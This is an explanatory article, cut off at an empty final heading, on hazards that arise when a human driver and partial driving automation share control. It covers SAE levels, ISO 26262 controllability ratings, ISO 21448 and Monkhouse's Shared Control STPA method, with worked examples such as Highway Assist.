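# Shared control between driver and automated system as a cause of hazards below SAE Level 4

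## The driving task, the SAE levels and the driver's part in safety

In road vehicles, shared control means that safe driving depends on both a human driver and a driving automation system, which is hardware and software that continuously steers, brakes or accelerates. Examples of such systems are adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, and lane centring, which steers the car along the middle of its lane. Dividing the driving between a person and a system creates hazards that neither would create alone.

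Suppose a car is travelling on a motorway at 110 km/h with cruise control and lane centring on when a crate falls from the lorry ahead and comes to rest in the lane. The driver steers to go round it. The lane-centring software cannot recognise the crate. It works from the painted lines and registers the manoeuvre as drift, so the steering motor pushes the wheel back towards the middle of the lane. The driver did not expect this resistance, and if it lasts half a second, the car travels 15 metres in that time. If the driver then pushes harder and the motor suddenly gives way, the car may swing further than intended, into the next lane, even though no part has failed and the driver has acted competently.

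### What driving consists of

The driver and the software in this case do different kinds of work. The psychologist John Michon published a model in 1985 that helps to distinguish them by dividing driving into three layers. At the strategy layer, a driver chooses a destination, a route and perhaps an arrival time, none of which requires an immediate response. The manoeuvring layer covers tasks in the next few seconds, such as negotiating a junction or choosing a speed to suit the weather. The control layer consists of the wheel and pedal movements that carry out a manoeuvre.

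Michon also held that a full model must show how information passes between the layers. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) give everyday examples in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*. A driver delayed by traffic starts to hurry, so strategy alters manoeuvring. A driver who suspects ice steers and brakes gently, so a judgement about the manoeuvre alters control.

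Lane centring operates at the control layer and has no access to the driver's plans. When the driver decides to steer around a crate, the system detects only torque on the steering wheel, which a knee resting against the rim can also produce. Designers therefore have to set a torque threshold above which the motor gives way. Any threshold they choose will cause the motor to resist some intended swerves and yield to some accidental contact.

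Driving also depends on knowing what is going on, which human-factors researchers call situation awareness. The most widely cited account of it, by Mica Endsley, has three levels (unrelated to the SAE levels). A person perceives what matters to the task, comprehends what it means, and projects what will happen next. The driver on the motorway sees a brown shape, understands that it is a solid object in the car's path, and foresees a collision in about two seconds. That is complete awareness of the road, but in a car with automation the driver needs all three levels for the software too. The driver must notice that lane centring is on, understand that it responds only to lines, and foresee that it will resist the swerve. The driver in the example knew none of this and would not have learned it from ordinary driving.

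A driver's awareness can also be good at one of Michon's layers and poor at another, and Monkhouse and colleagues describe research that combines the two models for this reason. For example, a driver who has let the car steer for half an hour may know exactly how far away the exit is but have little idea how much grip the tyres have.

### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry, first issued its classification of driving automation, J3016, in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dates from 20 September and replaces the April 2021 edition, which some catalogues still list as current. It keeps the six levels, 0 to 5, but rewords the one-line descriptions of Levels 1 to 5. Level 2, for instance, was described as "Partial Driving Automation" in 2021 and is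 now described as driver support for steering and speed, with continual supervision by the driver. SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions, and that J3016 is not a safety standard.

The levels are defined using a few terms. The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of driving. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO/SAE International, 2021), which SAE wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), divides this into six subtasks: steering, speed control, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. These correspond to Michon's manoeuvring and control layers. The task does not include choosing the route or destination. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather,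 in which the automation is permitted to operate. Fallback is the response when the automation fails or leaves this domain. Either the user drives on, or the user or the automation brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash.

The table pairs the 2026 descriptions, in shortened form, with the division of roles in the 2021 definitions.

| SAE level | Description | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who provides fallback | Limited domain? |
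|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver support for steering or speed | Automation does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | Driver support for steering and speed | Automation | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | Automated driving under defined conditions; a human must drive after an alert or evident malfunction | Automation | Automation | User, who becomes the driver | Yes |
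| 4 | Automated driving under defined conditions; no human driving needed to reduce risk | Automation | Automation | Automation | Yes |
| 5 | Automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive | Automation | Automation | Automation | No |

In 2017, SAE International drew up a flow chart for designers that shows how to assign a level to a new feature. A feature that controls neither steering nor speed continuously is Level 0, and one that controls only one of them is Level 1. A feature that controls both is Level 2 if the driver must supervise it in normal operation, and Level 3 if it needs no such supervision but relies on the driver for fallback. A feature that needs neither is Level 4 if its scope is limited and Level 5 if it is not.

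An SAE level belongs to the feature engaged at a given moment, not to the car, so the level can change several times during a journey. Cruise control alone is Level 1, and pressing the lane-centring button makes it Level 2. Each press changes the driver's duties, and a small symbol on the dashboard may be the only sign of the change.

A level also describes the role that the design assigns to a person, regardless of what that person does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. "Driver" or "user" in the table therefore indicates a duty and is not evidence that people carry it out.

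The SAE levels leave out automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control, lane keeping assistance and other systems that act only for a moment, because they do not perform part of the driving task continuously. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless places lane keeping assistance at Level 1, because it uses the term for a function that keeps the car centred all the time. The same product name can cover either a brief nudge at the lane edge or continuous steering, and a driver who has used one kind may expect the other to work the same way.

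Levels 3 and 4 differ in who is responsible for fallback. When Level 3 automation reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, a signal for the user to resume driving, and keeps driving for at least several seconds. Some Level 3 features can also pull over by themselves if there is a clear hard shoulder. ISO/SAE International explains that they remain at Level 3 because they cannot guarantee a minimal risk condition in every case within their domain. If the user never responds, the vehicle may stop in its lane, which the definitions treat as a last resort of the vehicle and not as fallback by the automation. Level 4 automation must always be able to reach a minimal risk condition itself, so by definition it does not depend on a driver.

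J3016 describes its levels as nominal, meaning that they are names for different arrangements, but people often read the numbers as a ranking in which higher is better. Kim and colleagues argue that a scale from 0 to 5 encourages this reading. Some manufacturers advertise "Level 2+", usually for systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. One of the people behind the 2021 revision rejected the label in an interview with SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), and said that there are no in-between levels. This is right by the definitions, because a hands-off system that needs a watching driver has the Level 2 division of roles. Kim and colleagues would prefer a scheme that separates what the system can do, and where, from what the person must do. Their evidence is modest (a three-hour workshop with seven experts, plus a reading of manuals and advertisements), but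 the confusion they describe is easy to see in the advertisements.

### Simultaneous inputs, supervision and handover

Driver and automation can depend on each other in three ways, and the levels differ in which of them occur.

Simultaneous inputs from the driver and the software are normal at Levels 1 and 2. Under cruise control the driver steers while the software manages speed, so they mostly work on different controls, although the driver can press the accelerator while the software is braking. Under lane centring both apply torque to the same steering column, as in the crate case. At Level 3 simultaneous inputs occur only when the driver overrides the automation or takes back control. Emergency braking and lane keeping assistance can oppose the driver even at Level 0, although SAE does not count them as driving automation.

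Supervision means that the driver watches the road and the automation, and steps in when necessary. Levels 1 and 2 require this continually. A Level 3 user may stop watching the road but must still attend to takeover requests and evident vehicle malfunctions, such as a collapsed suspension.

In a handover, control passes from the automation to the driver. Level 3 is designed to rely on handovers. They also happen at Levels 1 and 2, often with less notice. For example, lane centring may drop out when the painted lines disappear, and the driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, has to steer again at once. A Level 4 car with a steering wheel may also offer the driver control, for instance at a motorway exit. If the driver does not take over, the automation has to bring the car to a safe state, so safety does not depend on the driver's response.

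Some engineers reserve the phrase "shared control" for simultaneous inputs, especially haptic shared control, which is designed so that driver and software sense each other's forces through the steering wheel. Kim and colleagues point out that J3016 is of little help with that kind of collaboration. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) uses the phrase for the whole range of human-machine driving, from driver assistance to highly automated vehicles. The wider use is practical because one system can involve all three forms within a minute, as when a Level 2 driver supervises, then steers against the motor, then finds that the motor has switched itself off.

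### Hazards, causes and harm

Safety engineers use "hazard" to mean a state of the vehicle that can lead to harm in some traffic situations, rather than an object like the crate, as in ordinary speech. Harm is injury to people, and a hazard cause is whatever brings about the hazardous state.

In the motorway case, the hazard is that the car does not follow the path the driver is steering. On an empty road this might only annoy the driver, but with a crate ahead or a coach alongside it could kill someone. The same hazard can have quite different causes, such as a short circuit in the steering motor, a camera that detects a seam of tar as a lane line, or a motor and camera that are working correctly but oppose a swerve the designers did not provide for.

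Car engineers usually describe an accident as a chain of events in which a component malfunctions, the malfunction puts the vehicle into a hazardous state, and that state coincides with the wrong traffic situation to cause an accident. In the crate example, no component malfunctions. An analyst who starts from a list of parts that can break may therefore work through the whole list without considering a driver and a working motor pulling in opposite directions.

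### The driver as a safety measure

There is often time to act between a hazard and an accident, and car safety engineering has long relied on the driver to do so. This practice goes back to the first electronic controls, which manufacturers introduced in the 1980s to replace mechanical parts of the engine, such as the ignition. Within a decade, software controlled everything from the driver's demand for power to the mixture of air and fuel. The British government responded in the early 1990s by setting up the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), whose guidelines gave engineers a way to rate the danger of a failure. One factor in the rating was controllability, the ability of the people in danger to react correctly and in time.

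In its model of the vehicle, MISRA placed the driver inside the control loop and, as Monkhouse and colleagues observe, assumed that a driver in the loop is always aware of the situation. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic also required every moving vehicle to have a driver, and every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. These assumptions were reasonable for the electronics of the 1990s, because a person who had to steer and brake had to look at the road.

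The assumptions also justified handling faults simply, by switching the faulty function off until a garage could repair it. Whether this is safe depends on what the driver was doing just before. If cruise control switches off on a straight road, the driver presses the accelerator and carries on. If lane centring switches off halfway round a bend, steering is handed over to the driver at a moment they did not choose.

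ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, carries the reliance on the driver forward in its model of risk:

R = F(f, C, S)

Here R is the risk, f the frequency of the hazardous event, C its controllability, S the severity of the harm, and F some function of f, C and S. The frequency depends on how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, which the standard calls exposure (E), and on how often the system fails. Engineers do not estimate the failure rate at this stage, because the analysis is meant to determine how low it must be. They rate severity from S0 to S3, where S3 covers injuries that may well be fatal, and exposure from E0 to E4, where E4 covers situations that make up more than a tenth of average operating time. Controllability has four classes.

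| Class | Meaning | Drivers or other road users able to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more, but under 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% |

The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A (the least demanding) to D (the most demanding), which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and test the system. No integrity level is required if any rating is zero. Otherwise, the standard's lookup table matches the sum of the three class numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums require only ordinary quality management.

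Suppose a fault at motorway speed makes the lane-centring motor turn the wheel when it should not. A collision could easily be fatal, so severity is S3. Cars spend much of their time on fast roads, so exposure is E4. If the driver is holding the wheel and can resist the motor without effort, an engineer might argue for controllability class C1, and the sum 3 + 4 + 1 gives level B. If drivers are watching the road with their hands in their laps, fewer will catch the wheel in time, so the class becomes C2 and the requirement rises to level C. For a driver reading a message, the class is C3 and the requirement is level D. The motor, the fault and the road are the same in all three cases, so the assumption about the driver alone moves the system from the second-lowest integrity level to the highest. The step from C to D alone tightens the target for random hardware failures from under 10⁻⁷ per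 hour to under 10⁻⁸.

A manufacturer who assumes C1 when the correct class is C3 will therefore build the system to too low a standard, and every later document will look correct. This error is hard to catch by testing. If a share p of all drivers can avoid harm, the chance that n randomly chosen drivers all succeed is pⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.90 requires 0.90ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes 29 participants with no failures. For 0.99 it takes 299. A simulator trial of ordinary size can thus support C2 but not C1, and only for the kind of driver and the state of attention that the trial reproduced. Much of the classification therefore rests on judgement. Monkhouse and colleagues describe hazard analysis in the industry as desk work, with large spreadsheets of assumptions and "energetic discussions about probable driver controllability".

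Monkhouse and colleagues have a further objection, based on human-factors research which suggests that automation itself affects a driver's ability to notice hazards, react to them and stay aware of the situation. If so, controllability depends partly on the system whose risk the engineers are rating, and they cannot treat it as a fixed property of drivers. An improvement in lane centring that leads people to relax would make the system's rare faults less controllable. ISO 26262 does not forbid an analyst from taking this into account, but the formula does not show how.

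### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 covers only hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. A higher integrity level would make the motor on the motorway less likely to break, but it would not address the crate, because the motor was not broken. ISO 21448 fills this gap by covering the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation they are used in.

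The shortfall can be in performance, such as when low sun blinds a working camera. It can also be in the specification, such as when nobody defined how lane centring should behave if the driver swerves. In either case, the hazard arises only under a triggering condition, which is a feature of the road, the weather or the driver's behaviour that exposes the weakness. Much of the work under ISO 21448 consists of looking for these conditions, reducing the number of known hazardous scenarios, and gathering enough evidence to believe that few unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

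ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but could have predicted. A driver may switch on a motorway feature in a town, which can cause a hazard directly. Or the driver may stop watching the road, which creates no hazard by itself but leaves nobody to deal with the next one. ISO 26262 tends to treat inattention as a reason for a worse controllability rating. Under ISO 21448, designers have to anticipate and discourage it, for example by monitoring the driver's gaze. The latter standard does not cover deliberate abuse, such as hanging a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand.

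ISO published a preliminary version of the standard in 2019 for systems that need a vigilant driver, and the full 2022 standard covers levels 1 to 5. The 2019 version used the ISO 26262 scheme for rating risk, including its controllability classes and their difficulties. Its suggested sources for finding triggering conditions were prior knowledge and field data, which both favour events that have already happened. Monkhouse and colleagues note that the analyst must also conduct thought experiments, which become harder when the outcome depends on the surroundings and on how a person and a machine have divided the driving.

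## How hazard analysis finds causes in shared control

In March 2017, 41 functional safety specialists, mostly from suppliers and universities, met for about four hours at an industry conference to discuss how automation would affect their methods. Monkhouse, who ran the workshop, divided them into five groups and later searched the transcripts for recurring themes. One theme was that engineers would have to change the current notion of controllability, which rates how likely drivers are to avoid harm, before applying it to automated driving.

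The participants thought a rating should account for the driver's state of mind, the road conditions, other road users and the function that had failed. They also thought it should account for events before the hazard, because a driver who has let the car steer for a while may need longer to re-engage. They wanted analysts to consider hazards both with the driver in control and with the automation in control, and to include effects outside the car. For example, if software brakes hard for no good reason, the people most at risk may be in the vehicle behind. Many also thought that once drivers have given up control, the system should not ask them to take it back, especially when safety depends on a correct and prompt response.

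Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because Monkhouse had opened the session with a talk about the assumptions in ISO 26262 and two well-known papers on people's difficulties with automation. The workshop shows that practitioners recognised the problem, but it did not measure how many hazards their existing methods miss.

### The driver at the top of the diagram

One existing method already looks beyond broken parts. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas describe in a 2018 handbook, treats an accident as a failure of control. A system in this view consists of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and a command can be unsafe in its context even when every component works. The analysis has four steps:

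1. Define the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that can lead to them.
2. Draw a control structure diagram, which shows the controllers, their commands (called control actions) and the feedback they receive.
3. Ask four questions about each control action. Could it cause a hazard if the controller fails to provide it, provides it, provides it at the wrong time, or provides it for too long or too short a time? The answers are the unsafe control actions.
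4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about. These accounts are the loss scenarios.

Analysts conventionally put the controller with the most authority at the top of the diagram, so the driver usually goes there, with the automation underneath and the vehicle at the bottom. This layout fits a plant operator who watches gauges and changes settings. It also fits some of what drivers do, such as choosing a route or switching on cruise control.

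A diagram in which the driver commands the automation and the automation commands the wheels fits lane centring badly. It represents the driver and the automation as acting in turn, through instructions and reports, which Monkhouse calls traded control. In the motorway example with the crate, however, the driver and the steering motor were turning the same column at the same moment. The danger lay in how the two torques combined, and the diagram has nowhere to show that. An analyst working through its arrows could ask what happens if the driver cancels lane centring too late, but never ask what happens if both steer at once.

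An earlier extension of STPA, by the researcher France, added questions about what the operator believes and how they choose an action, but kept the operator at the top of the diagram. Monkhouse and Ward (2024), in *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, argue that road vehicles need a different diagram because the driver and automation may share low-level control tasks even when the feature provides partial or conditional automation.

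STPA allows an analyst to draw a second arrow from the driver straight to the steering, and a careful analyst would probably do so. Monkhouse's objection is therefore to how analysts usually draw the diagrams. It is a hypothesis based on published diagrams, and Monkhouse has no count of hazards that analysts missed because of this habit. A second complaint, about how detailed the diagrams are, is easier to verify. The diagram in a 2018 analysis of lane centring by Becker and colleagues for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has 26 elements and more than 20 control actions. The analyst must ask several questions about each action, so much of the effort goes into detail before anyone has considered the car as a whole.

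### The enhanced vehicle control model

Monkhouse and colleagues built their alternative from MISRA's model of the vehicle, in which a single box represented everything the driver does. They first tried splitting the box into a human part and a machine part. This cluttered the diagram but showed how differently a person and a set of sensors perceive the same road. They then replaced the box with Michon's three layers. The driver, the automation or both can perform the tasks in each layer, so the model doesn't have to place either above the other.

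The strategy layer passes route criteria down to the manoeuvring layer, which gives the control layer an action to carry out and limits to observe. The control layer turns these into commands to the steering, brakes and engine within milliseconds. The commands act on the road through the tyre contact patch, the small area where rubber touches the surface. Including this patch in the model helps the analyst remember that a correct command can still have the wrong result. For example, a steering angle that moves the car sideways on dry tarmac may do little on ice.

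Three further blocks carry information back up:

- *Sensing* stands for the driver's eyes and sense of balance, and for the automation's radar, lidar and cameras.
- *Models and perception* holds what each agent (the driver or the automation) currently takes to be the case, such as where other vehicles are and how fast the car is going.
- *Error* compares what the model predicts with what the senses or sensors report.

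The control layer routinely corrects small errors, as when a driver holds the wheel against a gust without thinking about it. An error that exceeds a threshold is passed to a higher layer, which for a person means conscious attention. A driver with a low threshold may take over when nothing is wrong, while a driver with a high threshold may keep using the automation beyond its limits.

The driver and the automated system each have their own model of the road, and the two models can differ. The University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020), a short account of the work by Monkhouse, mentions radar reflections from roadside structures and graffiti on speed signs. A person can usually make sense of these, but the software may slow down for an obstacle that is not there or hold the wrong speed. This surprises the driver, which can itself cause a hazard.

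### A car cuts in

Monkhouse and colleagues' most developed example is a car merging from the next lane while adaptive cruise control is on. The driver notices visual cues early, predicts where the other car is going and usually cancels cruise control before that car crosses the lane line. The cruise control does not respond until the other car is well into the driver's lane.

Some invented but realistic numbers show what the delay costs. Suppose the car with cruise control is doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the merging car is doing 22, so the gap between them closes at 8 metres per second. The driver spots the manoeuvre when the gap is 25 metres. Two seconds later, when the radar software accepts the other car as the one to follow, the gap is 9 metres. The steady braking needed to match speeds before the cars touch is

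a = v² / 2d

where v is the closing speed and d the gap. The driver who reacts at once needs 1.3 m/s², which is gentle. The cruise control needs 3.6 m/s². If its designers have limited it to 3 m/s², it has to ask the driver to brake, and more of the gap has gone by the time the driver does.

In the model, the driver's error block registers a mismatch as soon as the other car begins to drift, because the driver expected it to stay in its lane. The automation's error stays near zero for two more seconds because its data still show a clear lane. Neither has malfunctioned. An attentive driver compensates for the automation's delay, but one who has stopped watching, or who waits to see whether the automation will brake, loses the two seconds when the problem was easy to solve.

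### Highway Assist: losses, hazards and responsibilities

Monkhouse combined the model with STPA because an analyst using the model alone would not know what questions to ask, and called the result Shared Control STPA. The worked example is Highway Assist, a Level 2 feature that Alfa Romeo sells for multi-lane roads with a central reservation. It combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, using radar, cameras, satellite positioning and a map. The driver switches it on with a button on the steering wheel while cruise control is active. After a few seconds the rim of the speedometer lights up green, and the driver must then keep a light hold on the wheel. The driver can override the system at any time and may have to intervene with almost no warning.

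The first step names the people with something to lose, who are the car's occupants, other road users and the manufacturer. The losses are death and financial loss. There are four hazards, which in substance are as follows:

- H1: the car does not keep a safe position in its lane or a safe distance from other vehicles.
- H2: the car does not avoid something in its path.
- H3: the car slows so sharply that the vehicle behind has too little time to react.
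- H4: the car loses stability.

Shared Control STPA then adds a task that is not in the handbook. The analyst assigns each item on a list of *behavioural competencies*, the things somebody must be able to do for the car to travel safely. Some are the purpose of the feature, and the analyst finds others only by asking what would prevent the four hazards.

| Competency | What it involves | Who has it while Highway Assist is on |
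|---|---|---|
| Maintain position in lane | Find the lane boundaries and steer between them | Automation |
| Maintain speed | Hold the set speed | Automation |
| Follow other vehicles | Keep a steady gap to the vehicle ahead | Automation |
| Avoid obstacles | Recognise a collision risk, then steer or brake | Mainly the driver |
| Right-of-way decision | Respond to signs, priorities and lanes that end | Driver |
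| Respond to traffic conditions | Judge how weather and visibility affect the car | Driver |
| Perform surveillance | Watch the surroundings and the car's behaviour in them | Driver |

One agent may carry out a task while another checks it, so the analyst asks who does each task, who monitors it and who achieves safety, meaning who could spot danger developing and act in time. Monkhouse and colleagues had earlier tried this on three features. For ordinary adaptive cruise control, they assigned both controlling and monitoring speed to the system, since a simple feedback loop is enough. Under lane centring, the system steers, the driver and system both monitor the steering, and the driver achieves safety. Highway Assist is a feature of this second kind.

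Their third feature, Traffic Jam Assist, performs and monitors the steering and speed control it takes over, and shares responsibility for safety with the driver. They class it as Level 3 but require the driver to remain vigilant, although under SAE's definitions a feature that needs a vigilant driver is Level 2. As this error shows, the answers to the three questions describe the driver's duties more precisely than a level number does.

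Designers can also use the division of tasks as a safety measure. The cruise control in the 2020 analysis can brake the car to a standstill, but it will not start the car moving again until the driver presses a button. The radar might miss a pedestrian standing in front of the car, and a driver distracted during the stop would be unprepared for the car to pull away.

### Eighteen unsafe control actions

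In the second step, Monkhouse redraws the enhanced model as a control structure diagram and adds the competencies. The full version for Highway Assist has 12 competencies and 9 control actions. Only two of the nine control actions respond to both the driver and the automation. These are lateral adjustment (steering within or out of the lane) and longitudinal acceleration (which includes braking). The rest of the analysis covers only these two.

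The third step applies STPA's four questions to each of the two actions, first separately for each competency that can command the action and then for pairs of competencies acting together. This produces 18 unsafe control actions (UCAs).

| UCA | What happens | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lane centring does not steer when the car needs it to | H1 |
| 2, 3 | Nobody steers over the automation to avoid an object (2) or to leave a lane that is ending (3) | H2 |
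| 4 | Lane centring steers when no change of path is needed | H1 |
| 5, 6 | Lane centring steers back to the middle while the driver is avoiding an object (5) or changing lane (6) | H2 |
| 7, 8 | A steering input to avoid an object (7) or change lane (8) adds to one that lane centring is already making | H1 and H4 for 7, H4 for 8 |
| 9, 10 | The car does not slow for the vehicle ahead (9) or for an object (10) | H1, and also H2 for 10 |
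| 11, 13, 15 | Speed keeping (11), following (13) or obstacle avoidance (15) slows the car sharply with a vehicle close behind | H3 |
| 12, 14, 16 | The same three slow the car sharply on a slippery surface | H4 |
| 17 | Braking for an object comes too early or too late | H1, H2 |
| 18 | Braking comes too late after the automation has asked the driver to take over | H1, H2 |

A competent analyst with an ordinary diagram would find many of these. Numbers 5 to 8 and 18 are different because they arise only when two agents contribute to the same manoeuvre. Number 5 is the crate on the motorway.

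### From unsafe action to safety requirement

In the fourth step, analysts ask how each unsafe control action could happen. The STPA handbook gives two groups of questions, one about the controller and the information it receives, and the other about whether the vehicle carries out the command. Monkhouse adds two more groups. The first, which draws on France's work on operators' beliefs, covers how an agent evaluates events and keeps its model up to date. The second covers how an agent chooses an action and carries it out.

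The added questions also bring in time. They draw on a model by the psychologist Erik Hollnagel in which a person evaluates an event, selects an action and performs it. If these take times T_E, T_S and T_P, and the situation allows a time T_A, the response succeeds only if

T_E + T_S + T_P ≤ T_A

Automation can make it harder for a driver to respond in time. A driver who has not been watching takes longer to evaluate the situation, an unfamiliar warning slows the choice of response, and a late warning leaves less time to act.

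**UCA-1: lane centring does not steer when needed.** The handbook's questions reveal faults in the control software or the camera system, an out-of-date map that lets the feature run through roadworks, and a command that does not account for low grip. The added questions also reveal possible causes involving developers and the driver. Developers may have trained the camera system on white and yellow lines, so that it fails where the markings are red. The driver may believe that Highway Assist is steering when it is not, or may notice the car straying after a spell of inattention and correct so hard that the car becomes unstable.

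Three requirements follow: the owner's handbook must describe the feature's limits, the display must show clearly when the feature is steering, and the feature must not operate below 4 °C, when ice may form. The temperature limit is crude because it would disable the feature on many dry winter days, but it shows how a scenario about grip leads to a requirement that engineers can implement and test.

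In UCA-7, the driver steers around an object while lane centring is also steering. In the simplest scenario, the two inputs point the same way and add up, and the car swings out of its lane or loses grip. In another, the driver sees an object far ahead and feels the wheel move at the same moment. The automation is only making a routine correction, but the driver concludes that it has detected the object and leaves it to steer around it. In a third, the driver nudges the wheel by accident, and the software registers this as an override and switches off, so nobody is steering.

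Monkhouse addresses the added inputs by requiring the stability control system to cope with both inputs at once, and by forbidding the driver to switch that system off while Highway Assist is active. For the accidental nudge, a requirement must specify how large an input must be, and how long it must last, to cancel the feature. The draft wording has Highway Assist cancel at a steering angle of x radians or a steering rate of y radians per second. A development team would have to find x and y by experiment.

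These values set the threshold at which the motor gives way, but UCA-5 is a reason to lower it. In one UCA-5 scenario, the driver feels the resistance and gives up. In another, the driver steers too gently to cancel the feature, and it promptly undoes the manoeuvre. The corresponding requirement is that all commands from the automation must cease within a set number of milliseconds of any steering, braking or accelerator input by the driver. Taken literally, this would let an accidental nudge switch off the automated steering, which the UCA-7 requirement is meant to prevent. The two requirements are compatible only if the UCA-7 threshold defines what counts as an input for UCA-5. Shared Control STPA reveals this conflict but cannot determine where the threshold should lie.

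In UCA-18, braking comes too late after a takeover request. Highway Assist is following another vehicle when the gap suddenly shrinks, either because a car has cut in or because the vehicle ahead has pulled out to reveal a stationary one. The situation needs more braking than the automation can command, so it asks the driver to take over. The driver may be startled if they have never had such a request, and if they have lost track of the traffic, they have to work out whether to brake or change lane. The handbook's questions also cover the possibility that the software issues the request late or not at all, or that sunlight washes out a warning on the instrument panel.

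Suppose the stationary car comes into view 100 metres ahead when the vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second. Braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes 56 metres, which leaves 44 metres, or about a second and a half, before the brakes must take effect. If the software takes half a second to recognise the obstacle and issue the request, the driver has about one second to understand it and choose a response. Any braking by the automation in the meantime helps, but the driver has so little time that the analysis should include a scenario about a startled driver as well as one about a broken radar.

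Monkhouse derives written requirements from the steering actions but stops at scenarios for UCA-18. In the sunlight scenario, drivers clearly need a warning they can hear as well as see, and the thesis does require one for its Level 3 example.

### Automated lane keeping at Level 3

That example is the automated lane keeping system that UN Regulation 157 governs. In the version of the regulation that Monkhouse analysed, the system drives at up to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Monkhouse analysed the regulation's requirements rather than a single product. She sorted them by competency with text-analysis software and found 12 competencies for driving and 3 for managing the automation. Avoiding obstacles and transferring control had the most requirements. At least 5 clauses deal with whether the driver is available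 and attentive, and 19 with the transfer of control.

In the responsibility table, the driver and the automation share the work of carrying out and monitoring an emergency manoeuvre, but the driver is responsible for safety. This is because the system relies on braking and may not be able to steer sharply enough if the car begins to slide. Yet the analysis also assumes that the driver may be doing something else, such as choosing music, and may therefore not know that a skid has begun. Monkhouse does not resolve this problem, partly because the regulation does not state explicitly whether drivers may turn to other tasks.

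Unsafe control actions arise in the transfer of control as well as in steering and speed. The system may fail to issue a takeover request when bad weather weakens its sensors, issue one too late, or withdraw it before the driver has recognised it. It may also misclassify the driver's readiness, and so hand over control too early to an inattentive driver or begin an unnecessary emergency stop when the driver is alert and ready.

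The resulting requirements are more demanding than those for Highway Assist. The system must keep steering until the driver has acknowledged the request and the system has confirmed for a set time that the driver is available. The handover must last longer when other road users are nearby or the weather is poor. The system must also limit how fast the car's path can change when the driver first steers, because people who have been out of the loop tend to make a large first movement. In one scenario, a driver realises that the car is braking, reaches hurriedly for the brake pedal and hits the accelerator.

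### The safety case

Requirements do not by themselves persuade a regulator or a court that a car is safe. For this, engineers write a *safety case*, an argument backed by evidence. Monkhouse offers a template for the part that concerns shared control. Its main claim is that the feature avoids accidents caused by sharing control between driver and automation. Three claims support it:

- the analysis has identified all the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios that arise from shared control;
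- the safety requirements deal with all of them;
- tests, including tests that recreate the loss scenarios, show that the feature behaves safely.

The template helps because each loss scenario also serves as a test case. For instance, the accidental nudge becomes a test in which someone knocks the wheel at speed. An engineer at Oxbotica, a British developer of self-driving software, found the overall structure typical of the industry but thought it artificial to separate requirements about shared control from the rest. The section on testing is too thin for industrial use.

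The first of the three claims is the weakest, because an analyst can ask every question the procedure prescribes and still miss scenarios. The lane-keeping example also has no test results to support its third claim, because testing was not part of the research.

### Other methods

Monkhouse considered two other methods before settling on STPA. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), also by Hollnagel, assumes that everything in a system varies a little and that accidents happen when these variations combine into something the system cannot absorb. For example, a slightly late takeover request, a slightly tired driver and a slightly wet road might be dangerous only in combination. FRAM starts from what a system does and builds the model afterwards, so that early assumptions do not narrow the search. Monkhouse decided against it because the analysis was meant to start from the enhanced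 model, and because car companies rarely use FRAM. It might still suit questions of timing better than STPA, and Monkhouse suggests it for future work.

The second method, EAST, represents a system as a network of nodes and links. Banks and Stanton had used it to study adaptive cruise control. The blocks of the enhanced model were easy to turn into nodes, but Monkhouse could not see how to use the network to find the causes of hazards. The reasons for choosing STPA were therefore practical. Nobody in this research ran the three methods on the same car and compared the results.

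Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen had earlier used STPA for a different purpose, in a joint project that began in 2013. Tellis summarises the results in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*. The project considered one loss, a collision with a threatening object, and four hazards: leaving the road, losing grip or stability, coming too close to threatening objects, and breaking traffic rules. The hazards were the same at every level of automation, but the safety principles for the driver, the automation and the vehicle's other systems changed with the level.

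One of these principles bears directly on UCA-7. At Level 2 the automation must give priority to the driver's requests at any time, and at Level 3 it must also be able to tell the driver's inputs from its own. This makes clear who has authority, but it does not specify which movements of the wheel count as requests. The carmakers wanted the principles to leave each company free to find its own solution, and they do. Shared Control STPA addresses roughly what the principles leave open.

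### How well the method works

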